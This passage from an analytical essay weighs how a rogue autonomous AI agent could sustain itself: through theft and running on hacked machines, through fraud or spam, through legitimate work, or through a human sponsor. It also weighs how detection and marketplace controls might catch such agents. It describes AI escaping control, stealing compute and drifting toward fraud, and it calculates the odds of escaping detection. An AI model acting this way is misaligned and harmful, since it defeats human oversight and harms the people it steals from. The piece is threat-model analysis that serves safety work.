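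People who think theft matters more can answer that an agent already outside anyone's control has little reason to limit itself to honest work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* supports this view, because an agent running on a stolen machine pays no rent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that an advanced "unleashed" AI would use the methods of rogue states, including cyber theft and blackmail. Even an agent that starts out honest could change. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent adjusting its methods to increase revenue might find that spam or fraud pays better, although they think good safety training would make this less likely.

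If that is right, a model could become dangerous well before it could support itself through legitimate work. The losses in Andon Labs' trial would then be weak evidence of safety, because the agents had to find willing customers and work within the rules. A profit would still be an important warning, so an income threshold is useful alongside other warning signs, but developers shouldn't be reassured when a model fails to reach it.

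An agent would not need to earn income if a person paid its costs. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a loss of control requires only one individual to release a capable agent without safeguards, and that individual could also pay its bills. At a dollar an hour, this would cost about as much as an expensive hobby, and Masumori and colleagues already pay their agents an allowance of $15 a day. Some people have already done part of this. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and note that most such projects depend on a single source of money, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. A sponsor can lose interest, however, and the agent would then need income.

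Others expect that someone would detect such an agent early. Honest work would make the agent very visible, because it has to deal with clients, marketplaces and hosting companies, and the big marketplaces ask for a person's identity documents. If each job carried a 1% chance that somebody would report the agent and get its account closed, it would have only a 17% chance of getting through the 176 jobs that pay for one month on its own machine. It would have a 95% chance of getting through five jobs.

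Detection is therefore a bigger obstacle for an agent that must pay for a large machine than for a cheap one that works occasionally, and it happens only if somebody is looking. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies watch for unusual patterns of automated renting and make it harder for fully automated customers to take part in some markets. They argue that such controls would affect how common these agents are but couldn't rule them out. That is probably true, but keeping them rare would still help a great deal, because the worst outcomes in METR's threat model depend on large numbers of copies.
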